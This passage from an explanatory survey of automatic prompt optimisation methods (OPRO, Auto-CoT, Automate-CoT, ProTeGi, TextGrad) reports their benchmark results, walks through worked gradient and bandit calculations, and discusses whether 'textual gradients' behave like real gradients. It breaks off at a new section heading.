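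Giving the optimiser a history of earlier instructions and their scores clearly helped. When Yang and colleagues asked the same optimiser for 50 instructions at once, giving it only solved questions and the starting instruction with its score, none of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem". Hiding the scores in the meta-prompt also made the search worse. This seems to conflict with APE, where further rounds added little, but the difference is probably in the tasks. In most of APE's tasks, the hard part is working out what the examples have in common, and once a candidate instruction states that correctly, there is little left to gain. GSM8K is obviously a set of maths problems, so the search there has to find a phrase that works well with the particular model, which can only be judged from the scores.

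In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues measured how much the history helped on four other reasoning tasks. With GPT-4 as optimiser and GPT-3.5 as target, accuracy was 64.8% when the optimiser saw only the current prompt and its score, and 65.9% when it also saw the most similar earlier prompts. Adding a written criticism of the errors, as ProTeGi does, lowered accuracy slightly in all 15 settings they tried. Most of these effects were about a point or less.

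### GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

The target model in OPRO's main experiment was PaLM 2-L, a Google model not trained to follow instructions. The search therefore placed each phrase at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had already begun to write. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

| Opening phrase | Where it came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | | 34.0% |
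| APE's phrase | APE, using InstructGPT | 58.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | OPRO's starting point | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Written by people | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | OPRO, PaLM 2-L as its own optimiser | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO, instruction-trained PaLM 2-L as optimiser | 80.2% |

PaLM 2-L could improve its own prompt nearly as well as its instruction-trained version could. The best prompt GPT-4 found in the same role scored 74.5%.

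Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the test set partly determined the winners. With 1,319 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of only about one point, so this selection can't account for a gain of eight points. It matters more for their other target, text-bison, which had instruction training. On that model, "Let's think step by step" scored 64.4%, the best OPRO instruction 68.5%, and GPT-4's best instruction 62.7%. Text-bison was also less sensitive to wording in general, scoring 56.8% with no instruction.

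BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks. OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of them with PaLM 2-L as the target model and on 15 with text-bison. The largest gains over human-written prompts were around 50 points. Each task has at most 250 questions and the search used a fifth of them, so it compared hundreds of instructions on 50 questions or fewer. As one would expect, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy.

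Some of these gains come from information rather than phrasing. One task asks which edit of a film or artist's name is funny. Starting from no instruction, the search raised training accuracy from 64% to 82%. The instruction it found is close to a worked example, since it explains that the jokes replace letters to make similar-sounding words and gives three examples, including "Schindler's Lost".

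GSM8K offers a purer case of prompt sensitivity. Yang and colleagues compared three phrases on PaLM 2-L that say nearly the same thing:

- "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%.
- "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%.
- "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%.

None of the three instructions contains any information about the problems. The third combines the other two, yet it scored 11 points below the worse of them. I don't see how anyone could predict that from reading them, which is a good reason to measure. An optimiser can also be close to a good instruction and still propose a poor one, which is why OPRO samples eight at each step.

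### Do small models make poor optimisers?

Yang and colleagues used large commercial models throughout. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with open models, using each as both optimiser and target. The table compares OPRO's best instruction with "Let's think step by step", alone and with two worked examples.

| Model | "Step by step" | With two worked examples | OPRO |
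|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO helped Gemini Pro but did worse than a stock phrase on three of the four open models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimise their own prompts, but size doesn't explain the pattern well, because the smallest model gained from OPRO and the 70-billion-parameter model lost the most. OPRO produced the same strange instruction for both, "The correlation is present".

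The 70B result suggests that the model failed to propose good instructions, not that the search failed to recognize them. The search scored candidates on about 260 questions, which gives a standard deviation of about three points. If the model had ever proposed "Let's think step by step", that instruction would very probably have outscored one that was 11 points worse. The wording of the meta-prompt also mattered a great deal. Across four versions of it, Llama 2 13B's final instructions scored from 10.4% to 31.2%, so someone still had to engineer the meta-prompt by hand.

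Later work partly agrees. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), OPRO with Gemma 2 9B wrote a prompt for a two-label classification task that replaced the valid labels with invalid ones, "Positive" and "Negative". With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, OPRO produced large gains on two tasks and a small one on the classification task, but lowered accuracy on a fourth. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) also notes that optimisers of around 13 billion parameters fail on hard tasks. Its remedy is a small model trained specifically to improve prompts, which matches or beats earlier methods.

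By late 2026, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues had found, in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), that their method still works when Qwen3.5-9B, a model smaller than Llama 2 13B, is both optimiser and target. The method gives the optimiser more help than OPRO does, letting it act as an agent that can read the target's wrong answers, revise the prompt, run a new test and go back to an earlier version. The improvement may therefore come from the newer model, the extra information or both, and nobody seems to have run plain OPRO on the same model to find out. Dumitrescu and colleagues also show that the ranking of methods can change from one run to the next, which is a reason to be careful with Zhang and colleagues' table, where each model has a single OPRO result.

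The optimiser can be large even when the target is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, used the large model GLM-5 to write prompts for five current open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They allowed only 250 answers from the target per search, a tiny fraction of what the original OPRO runs used. Across seven benchmarks, OPRO averaged 61.5%, against 59.0% for the starting prompt, and beat the four other existing methods in the comparison. The starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which doesn't describe the task, so even a modest instruction could help. On a coding benchmark, OPRO lowered the score by about a point.

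### Sixty human prompts and a captain's log

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, compared prompts that models wrote for themselves with human-written ones on GSM8K. For the human prompts, they wrote five openers ("You are an expert mathematician"), three task descriptions and four closers ("This will be fun!"), each set including a blank. These combine into 60 system messages (text the model receives before the user's question). They tested all 60 on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, using the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 test questions. Every prompt also contained four worked examples.

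Each model then used DSPy, a library that generates candidate prompts and keeps the one with the best score, to write its own system message and an opening for its answers. This search used a separate set of questions of the same size.

Battle and Gollapudi conclude that the self-written prompts are better and generalise better. They base this on the average over two sets of questions, but the search had used one of those sets to choose the self-written prompt. On that set, the self-written prompt scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and size. On the other set, the best human prompt scored higher in 11 and tied in one. That comparison is biased the other way, towards the human prompts, because Battle and Gollapudi seem to have picked most of the best human prompts by their scores on the same questions.

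The average of all 60 human prompts is a fairer baseline because it involves no selection. The table gives accuracy on the 100 questions the search did not use, with the models writing out their reasoning.

| Model | No system message | Average of the 60 | Best of the 60 | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47% | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63% | 66% | 70% | 60% |

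On new questions, the self-written prompts did about as well as a typical human-written prompt on the two smaller models and somewhat worse on the largest. With 100 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of nearly five points, so the experiment can't reliably rank the prompts. On the questions used for the search, the self-written prompts had led the best human-written ones by 15 to 22 points. That lead is larger than lucky selection would normally produce, but it didn't carry over to the new questions.

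The experiment became famous for the odd prompts that won. With 50 questions to work from, Llama 2 70B produced a system message that began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence", and an opening for its answers written as a Star Trek captain's log. With 100 questions, its prompt included the line "The life of a president's advisor hangs in the balance". Mistral's winning prompt was an instruction to say whether the sum of two numbers is even or odd, which is not the task. One of Llama 2 13B's prompts gives the solution to 2x + 3 = 7 as x = 4, when the answer is 2.

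In Communications of the ACM's *Automating Tools for Prompt Engineering*, Battle says of the Star Trek prompt that "I would never have written something like that as a person", and suggests that models do well because they consider a wider range of possibilities than people do. But the scores could also mean that the search chose this prompt largely by chance. The prompt got 66% on the questions used to choose it and 52% on the 50 new ones, where using no system message got 60%. The four worked examples already showed the models what to do, and on 100 questions the scores of the 60 human messages had a standard deviation of less than two points. If the system message makes that little difference, a search over a small set of questions can easily settle on one that has nothing to do with maths.

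## Automate-CoT: selecting worked examples that the model wrote

Automate-CoT searches for better worked examples, whereas APE and OPRO search for a better instruction. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023) had the target model write the examples, then trained a set of probabilities to pick the ones that helped it most. Like AutoPrompt, the method uses a gradient, but it estimates the gradient from the model's outputs without access to its weights.

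Each worked example contains a question, some reasoning and an answer. In 2022, researchers usually wrote them by hand, up to eight per task, and the results depended on details that are hard to judge in advance, such as the order of the examples and the length of their reasoning. When Shum and colleagues shuffled eight handwritten GSM8K examples ten times, the worst order scored 59.8%, 3.3 points below the published result. With the handwritten examples, which take two or three steps, a model solved 83% of two-step problems and 25% of seven-step problems. With nine-step examples, it solved 70% of the two-step problems and 40% of the seven-step problems.

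### Auto-CoT: one example from each cluster

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced Auto-CoT, a method that needs only questions, without correct answers or a human writer. It groups similar questions into clusters, usually eight, and takes the question nearest the centre of each. The model answers that question after the phrase "Let's think step by step", and its answer becomes a worked example. If the question is longer than 60 tokens or the reasoning takes more than five steps, Auto-CoT tries the next question in the cluster.

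The method clusters questions because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar ones. InstructGPT got 128 of 600 arithmetic problems wrong without examples. When its prompt contained its own solutions to similar questions, it still got 46.9% of those 128 wrong, compared with 25.8% when the solved questions were random. In one problem, the model had to work out how long a chef would take to cook the rest of his potatoes. In the similar examples, it had worked out the time for all the potatoes, and it repeated the error. Taking one question from each cluster makes it less likely that several examples contain the same mistake.

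With InstructGPT, Auto-CoT matched or slightly beat handwritten examples on all ten datasets tested. On GSM8K, it scored 47.9%, compared with 46.9% for the handwritten examples.

### Write, discard, select

Automate-CoT does need correct answers, and uses them at every stage after the first.

1. **Write.** The model receives a few handwritten examples and writes a solution to each of a batch of training questions.
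2. **Discard.** A program drops every solution whose final answer is wrong, and keeps a pool of 100 that are right.
3. **Select.** A training procedure chooses four to eight examples from the pool, depending on the task.

The handwritten examples in the first step are nearly unnecessary. Replacing them with "Let's think step by step" lowered the final accuracy on GSM8K from 49.7% to 49.1%.

The second step assumes that a right answer comes from right reasoning. This assumption is fairly safe for a maths problem, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number, but much less safe for a yes-or-no question, where bad reasoning should reach the right answer about half the time. One of the examples that Automate-CoT selected asks whether a moose would be too much for a minotaur to devour whole. The model's solution puts the weight of each at about 1,000 pounds and concludes yes. The label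 was also yes, so the example stayed in the pool.

### A gradient over choices

Automate-CoT gives each example's place in the prompt its own probability distribution over the pool. To build a prompt, a program draws one example for each place. It then runs the model on some training questions and records the loss. After several such draws, it makes the examples from better-than-average prompts more likely and those from worse-than-average prompts less likely. This is a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which "policy" means the rule for making choices. For place i, the estimate and the update are

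$$g_i=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L_k-\bar L\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P\big(t_i^{(k)}\big),\qquad p_i\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}\big(p_i-\eta\,g_i\big)$$

Here I is the number of prompts drawn, L_k is the loss with the k-th prompt, and L̄ is the average loss. The list p_i holds the probabilities for place i, t_i^(k) is the example drawn for that place in the k-th prompt, and η is the step size. If the drawn example had probability p, the last factor in the sum is a list with 1/p in that example's position and −1/p in all the others. The projection, "proj", adjusts the result so that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

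Unlike AutoPrompt's gradient, Automate-CoT's doesn't require the model's weights. It only requires differentiating log P, and the program computes P from probabilities it set itself. The model is needed only to compute the loss. Shum and colleagues computed the loss from the log-probability of the answer, which OpenAI's interface returned at the time, so they needed grey-box access. The technique can also work without log-probabilities. *Meta-Sel* (2026) includes a policy-gradient baseline whose reward is the accuracy of the model's predictions, which can be computed from text alone.

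### One update with three candidates

Suppose the prompt has a single place and the pool has three examples, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. The program draws two prompts. The one with A has a loss of 0.4 and the one with B has a loss of 0.8, so the average is 0.6 and the differences from it are −0.2 and +0.2. Since 1/p is 3, the gradient is

$$g=-0.2\,(3,-3,-3)+0.2\,(-3,3,-3)=(-1.2,\;1.2,\;0)$$

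With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Example | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | +0.12 | 0.453 |
| B | 0.333 | −0.12 | 0.213 |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

The new probabilities already add up to 1, so the projection has nothing to do.

Subtracting the average loss makes this update sensible. If we instead use the raw losses, 0.4 and 0.8, and divide by the number of draws, the probabilities after projection are 0.333 for A, 0.213 for B and 0.453 for C. C gains the most, even though the program never tried it. Such errors average out over many updates, but every update costs money.

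Even with the subtraction, the estimate is noisy. A real prompt has up to eight examples but only one loss, so a poor example drawn with seven good ones gets credit for their result. The program needs many draws to separate the good examples from the poor ones. Shum and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $7 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with about $63 for fine-tuning that model on 8,000 examples.

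People who have the weights can avoid much of this sampling. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes a true gradient with respect to the input vectors, using open models of up to 34 billion parameters. The method runs the model with a few reference sets of examples, then estimates the loss for other sets with the same straight-line approximation as AutoPrompt. This was up to 37.7 times faster than running the model on every set, and the chosen examples outperformed those from the strongest existing method by 11% on average. The reported approximation errors are mostly below 1%, but these are squared relative errors, so 1% means the estimate is off by about 10%.

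### Results against handwritten examples and Auto-CoT

Shum and colleagues used 100 questions to train the probabilities and another 100 to choose the final set of examples. They tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (a version of InstructGPT) and code-davinci-002 (Codex), on eleven datasets. The table gives average accuracy for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | InstructGPT, handwritten | InstructGPT, Automate-CoT | Codex, handwritten | Codex, Automate-CoT |
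|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (5 datasets) | 62.3% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Commonsense (2) | 69.5% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Joining the last letters of words (1) | 56.6% | 58.9% | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Other language tasks (3) | 80.3% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 81.7% |

The gains are modest but appear on every dataset with both models. The evidence is weakest for the letter task with InstructGPT, because the Auto-CoT paper lists 59.0% for handwritten examples there, which would leave no gain.

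On the six datasets that allow a comparison using InstructGPT, Automate-CoT beat Auto-CoT by an average of 2.3 points on the three arithmetic datasets and 2.1 on the two commonsense ones, but scored 0.8 points lower on the letter task. I would have expected a larger difference, since Automate-CoT uses several hundred correct answers and Auto-CoT uses none. Shum and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over all eleven datasets, Automate-CoT averaged 76.4%, a simple clustering method 73.8%, and handwritten examples 73.6%.

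In further tests on GSM8K with Codex, most of the gain came on problems of medium length. Accuracy on five-step problems rose from 48% with handwritten examples to 63% with the selected ones, while accuracy on two-step problems rose by only a point. The selected examples took between three and eight steps, a wider range than the handwritten ones. The order of the examples mattered less than which ones were used. Five random orders of the selected examples averaged 67.1%, compared with 68.4% for the order the search chose and 63.1% for the handwritten examples.

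Automate-CoT beat the handwritten prompt when it had 20 or more examples to choose from, but not when it had only 10. Random sets from the full pool varied widely in accuracy, though on GSM8K and one commonsense dataset their average accuracy was higher than that of the handwritten examples. So on some tasks, the model's own solutions worked well as examples even without selection.

### Examples or instructions?

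In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the benefits of optimising examples and optimising instructions. They mainly optimised prompts for a PaLM 2 model on BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Each prompt contained three examples, which were the model's own correct answers to validation questions. Any instruction search produces such answers anyway. The table shows test accuracy with the starting instruction, "Let's think step by step", and with instructions from ProTeGi, the best of the four instruction optimisers they tried.

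| Examples | Starting instruction | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 68.1% |
| Random | 66.9% | 70.8% |
| One from each cluster | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Best of 32 random sets | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Best set after repeated swaps | 72.9% | 77.3% |

Optimising only the examples raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 7.8 for optimising only the instruction. Optimising both raised it the most but took twice as many trials. When Wan and colleagues divided the original number of trials between the two searches, the combination still beat either search alone.

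Picking one example from each cluster did no better than picking at random. This doesn't contradict Auto-CoT, because its clusters were mainly meant to avoid repeating the same mistake, and Wan and colleagues had already removed the wrong answers.

Wan and colleagues found that choosing the best of 32 random sets on the validation questions gained about four points over using a single random set, which is more than Automate-CoT's average gain over handwritten examples. Shum and colleagues compared Automate-CoT with the average random set, not with the best of many, so their experiments don't show whether the policy gradient finds better sets than random search does. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat each set of examples as a slot machine with an unknown payout and test only the most promising ones. They report the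 same accuracy as the best existing methods with 87% fewer calls to the model.

Examples seem to work largely because the model imitates them. In one task, each person in a chain says whether the previous person is lying, and the model has to decide whether the last person is telling the truth. The best examples go through the chain one person at a time, and accuracy rose from 55% to 97% with these examples. Optimised instructions often described the same steps but had less effect.

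Some of the gain from optimising instructions also came from examples. ProTeGi's best instruction for an adjective-ordering task contained four solved questions, copied from the model's earlier mistakes. The whole instruction scored 84.5%, the solved questions alone scored 80.5%, and the rest of the instruction scored 71.0%.

### Newer models gain less from examples

Later results are less favourable to examples. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested MIPROv2, which can optimise instructions and examples together or instructions alone, on GPT-4.1 Mini. Over six benchmarks, it averaged 58.7% with both and 57.1% with instructions alone. The whole advantage came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Examples raised the score there from 38% to 58%. On the other five benchmarks, the average was 58.8% with examples and 61.0% without. Their own method,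 GEPA, rewrites only the instructions and averaged 65.2%. They credit this partly to newer models being better at following instructions, but GEPA also searches differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of examples.

For maths, examples may now do little more than show the format of the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common scoring programs marked some correct answers wrong when models were given no examples. The programs took the last number in a response as the answer, but these models had been instructed to put their answer inside a box. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 models generally did as well or better without examples. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still did significantly better with examples. Format is unlikely to explain Automate-CoT's gains, since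 the handwritten examples also showed the model a format. However, the gains might not appear on a current model.

Examples can even lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason at length before answering, by giving them high-quality solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The models sometimes copied steps that did not apply to the new problem, much as InstructGPT had done with the potatoes. A better approach was to have the model compare the two problems, write down which techniques carry over, and then solve the new problem without the example in view. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34% with no examples to 48%.

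Even so, examples remain widely used. The October 2026 survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* still describes performance as highly sensitive to the choice and order of examples in a prompt, and calls examples written by models an effective alternative to those chosen by people.

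## ProTeGi and TextGrad: written criticism in place of gradients

A low score shows that an instruction is poor, but not what is wrong with it. OPRO's optimiser works mainly from scores, so it has little information about what to change. In ProTeGi and TextGrad, a model reads the target model's wrong answers, writes a criticism of the prompt, and revises the prompt to address it. Both papers call this criticism a textual gradient because it is meant to show how to improve a prompt, as a gradient shows how to improve a model's weights. Neither method computes a numerical gradient, so both work on models available only through a paid API.

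In late 2025, a team at Amazon tested whether these criticisms behave like gradients. The criticisms mostly did not, although the methods still improved prompts.

### ProTeGi: criticise, rewrite and select

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. The method starts with a short instruction and some labelled questions, then repeats these steps for about six rounds.

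1. Run the target model with the current prompt on 64 training questions, and collect the errors.
2. Show a model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Each reason is a textual gradient.
3. For each reason, show a model the prompt, the errors and the reason, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
5. Test the candidates, keep the best four, and start the next round from all of them.

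One group of four errors leads to four criticisms, which produce four rewrites and eight paraphrases, for a total of 12 new prompts. To limit testing, the program keeps a random eight for each of the four current prompts, which leaves 32 to test. Carrying several prompts forward is called beam search, and it means that a prompt that is only third-best now can still lead to something better.

Testing 32 candidates on 50 questions each would take 1,600 answers per round, and many would go to prompts that were plainly bad after ten. ProTeGi therefore treats the candidates as slot machines, as Purohit and colleagues do with sets of examples, and spends more tests on the promising ones. This is called a bandit procedure. At every step, the program tests the candidate with the highest value of

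$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of questions it has been tested on, t is the step number, and c is a constant, which Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. The second term gives a bonus to prompts that have been tested less. Suppose each step uses four questions and the program has reached step 16. Prompt A has averaged 0.80 on 16 questions, and prompt B has averaged 0.75 on four. A's total is 0.80 + 2√(2.77/16) ≈ 1.63 and B's is 0.75 + 2√(2.77/4) ≈ 2.42, so the program tests B next. If B does badly, its total falls quickly and the program tests another prompt.

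The bandit procedure made a clear difference. With an average of 50 questions per candidate, it scored 0.85 at detecting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got the same number of questions. (These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses.)

### One revision

Another test task was to detect hate speech in online comments. The starting prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" One commenter complained that a man in New Zealand would get at most 27 years in prison, and asked bitterly whether this was because Muslim lives don't matter. The target model answered yes, but the label was no.

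According to the model's criticism, the prompt assumed that hate speech is always explicit and direct, but this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The rewritten prompt asked whether the text contains language that targets people for their religion, gender or other personal characteristics.

The new prompt is more precise, but it has little to do with the criticism, since it doesn't mention sarcasm or indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that the model didn't use the criticism here and instead redefined hate speech from its prior knowledge.

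Other revisions misstated the task. After the target model failed to flag a request for child-grooming techniques as an attempt to break a chatbot's rules, the rewritten prompt told it to look for messages about child grooming instead. In a lie-detection task where "Yes" meant that a statement was a lie, one rewrite made "Yes" mean that the statement was true, so a model that followed it perfectly would get every label backwards. Such prompts do little harm as long as the program tests them before keeping them.

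### How much the criticism adds

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% over four yes-or-no tasks. Engineers had written those prompts in one quick pass, which left plenty of room for improvement. A search that only paraphrases is a more informative baseline. It rewords prompts the way APE does and tests the same number of candidates, but without seeing any errors. ProTeGi beat it by 3.9%, so rewording and selection alone achieved most of the improvement.

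Pryzant and colleagues repeated this comparison 12 times, allowing only six test questions per candidate. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | ProTeGi | Paraphrasing only |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 95% | 94% |
| Sarcasm in Arabic tweets | 87% | 86% |
| Attempts to break a chatbot's rules | 81% | 76% |
| Lies by politicians and others | 64% | 62% |

The standard errors are all below one point, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small on three of the tasks. In a separate test, scores peaked after about three rounds.

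### TextGrad and the chain rule

ProTeGi improves a single prompt whose output is the final answer. Many systems call a model several times, perhaps once to pick out the relevant facts, once to draft an answer, and once to check it. When the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which prompt to change.

Neural networks pose the same problem, because an error at the output may come from weights many layers earlier. Training solves it with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network using the chain rule. Suppose y = 2x and the loss is L = (y − 10)². At x = 3, y is 6 and L is 16. The derivative of L with respect to y is 2(6 − 10) = −8, and the derivative of y with respect to x is 2, so

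$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dx}=-8\times 2=-16$$

Raising x by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 1.6, and it does lower it by 1.56.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) follows this procedure with text instead of numbers. The prompt replaces x, the target's answer replaces y, and an evaluation of the answer replaces the loss.

| Backpropagation | TextGrad |
|---|---|
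| Compute dL/dy | Ask a model to criticise the answer in the light of its evaluation |
| Multiply by dy/dx to get dL/dx | Show a model the prompt, the answer and the criticism, and ask how to improve the prompt |
| Move x a small step against dL/dx | Ask a model to rewrite the prompt using that advice |

In the notation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the middle row is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}}=\nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Answer},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Answer}}\Big)$$

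where ∇_LLM stands for a call to a model and the fractions stand for written criticisms. In a longer system, TextGrad repeats this step backwards from the final output, with one call for each link between components. Where backpropagation would add up the gradients from several questions, TextGrad joins the criticisms end to end. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as "a metaphor" in one place and automatic differentiation as "a strong analogy" in another.

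TextGrad can revise any text, and the paper also applies it to computer code, molecules and radiotherapy plans. In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticisms used to improve prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo. TextGrad ran for 12 rounds with three training questions in each, and accepted a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions. The table compares TextGrad with the starting prompt, which already told the model to think step by step, and with eight worked examples chosen by DSPy.

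| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy's examples | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The first two tasks had only 100 test questions, so chance gives each score a standard deviation of about four points. Chance could explain the gain on sorting, but the gain on counting is too large for that.

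TextGrad's final GSM8K prompt instructs the model to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps, explain each calculation and check the result. Anyone could have given this advice about any maths problem without seeing the 36 training questions.

### Where the chain rule breaks down

*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) points out that TextGrad's formula for criticising one input ignores the other inputs. In calculus, if y = a × b, the derivative of y with respect to a is b, so the effect of changing a depends on b. But when a model criticises an instruction, TextGrad's formula includes only the instruction and the answer, not the question the instruction was meant to help answer.

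Their own method adds the neighbouring inputs. They tested it on a six-prompt system that judges whether political statements are lies, removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| No criticism | 66.0% | 2.8 |
| Criticism without the neighbouring inputs | 63.2% | 4.1 |
| No validation before accepting a change | 49.2% | 5.0 |

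The top three rows differ too little, given the standard errors, to show that criticism helped. Validation clearly helped, since accuracy fell by 22 points without it.

Long chains cause further trouble. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include one of TextGrad's inventors, found that criticism grows longer at every link as each model adds its own analysis, until the correction that matters is hard to find. Summarising the criticism keeps it short but makes it vague, so an exact correction to a line of code can become advice to "improve algorithm efficiency". Systems with as few as 10 to 20 components can run into these problems. The paper proposes criticising each component separately, without passing criticism back along the chain.

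### A test with deliberately wrong answers

These studies tried to repair the analogy. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the analogy holds. They turned to this question after trying many versions of the experiments for a different project that relied on it.

A real gradient depends on the labels, so training a network on wrong answers moves it towards those answers. Melcer and colleagues reasoned that criticism based on wrong answers should likewise produce worse prompts.

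They ran experiments on three datasets, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to answer questions and to revise prompts. GPQA Diamond contains 198 expert-level science questions. The other two come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard. In Web of Lies, the model works out who is telling the truth from what people say about one another, and in Multistep Arithmetic it calculates with invented operators. Each search started from a minimal prompt, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question", and made one pass through 30 training questions, three at a time.

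The researchers varied three things.

- **Labels.** The optimiser received correct answers, no answers or wrong answers. For GPQA, the wrong answer was the next option on the list. For arithmetic, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the right answer.
- **Method.** Some searches used TextGrad's three calls, and others made a single request for a better prompt. Two controls used no training questions at all. In one, the model rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, and in the other it rewrote the prompt to improve the quality and accuracy of the output.
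- **Validation.** Some searches accepted every revision. Others wrote three candidates at a time and accepted the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

The experiments included 30 runs of each version without validation, but only five with it because of the cost. Even so, they used about $42,500 worth of tokens.

### What the test found

The table summarises the results without validation, where the evidence is strongest. "No difference" means no statistically significant difference.

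| Comparison | GPQA | Web of Lies | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels against correct ones | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| No labels against correct ones | No difference | Worse | No difference |
| Three calls against one | No difference | Better | No difference |
| "Improve" with no data against the starting prompt | Better | No gain | Better |
| Three calls with correct labels against "improve" | Better | Better | Better |

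Wrong labels caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons, including those with validation. In five, the runs with wrong labels had the higher average.

The three calls that imitate the chain rule beat a single request only on Web of Lies. On arithmetic, the single request did better, but the difference was not significant. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic, but seems to have made the prompt worse on Web of Lies. Rephrasing the prompt did not help on any task.

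Feedback still did better than the "improve" request on all three datasets. The paper's main text mentions this for Web of Lies and arithmetic, and the appendix lists a significant difference for GPQA too (p = 0.0045). So the training questions were useful, even though their correct answers mostly were not.

Melcer and colleagues also let the search run for 100 steps, or ten passes through the same 30 questions. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas an ordinary network trained this way would start to memorise the answers. When the labels were wrong, the model never learned to give the wrong answers. A prompt could easily have listed all 30 answers, and the instructions to the optimiser did not forbid it.

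Their explanation is that revisions rarely draw on any particular question. They mostly fix the answer's format and the general method, for example by telling the model to reason in steps or to answer briefly enough to fit the length limit. An optimiser can tell from the questions and the target's attempts that such advice is needed, whether or not the labels are right. TextGrad's GSM8K prompt fits this description.

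It may also explain the odd result on Web of Lies, where missing labels did harm but wrong labels did not. Claude often answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, which was usually wrong. A randomly chosen answer would rarely be "unknown" for all three, so even a wrong label would give the optimiser evidence that the target was answering "unknown" too readily.

### A false criticism that raised the score

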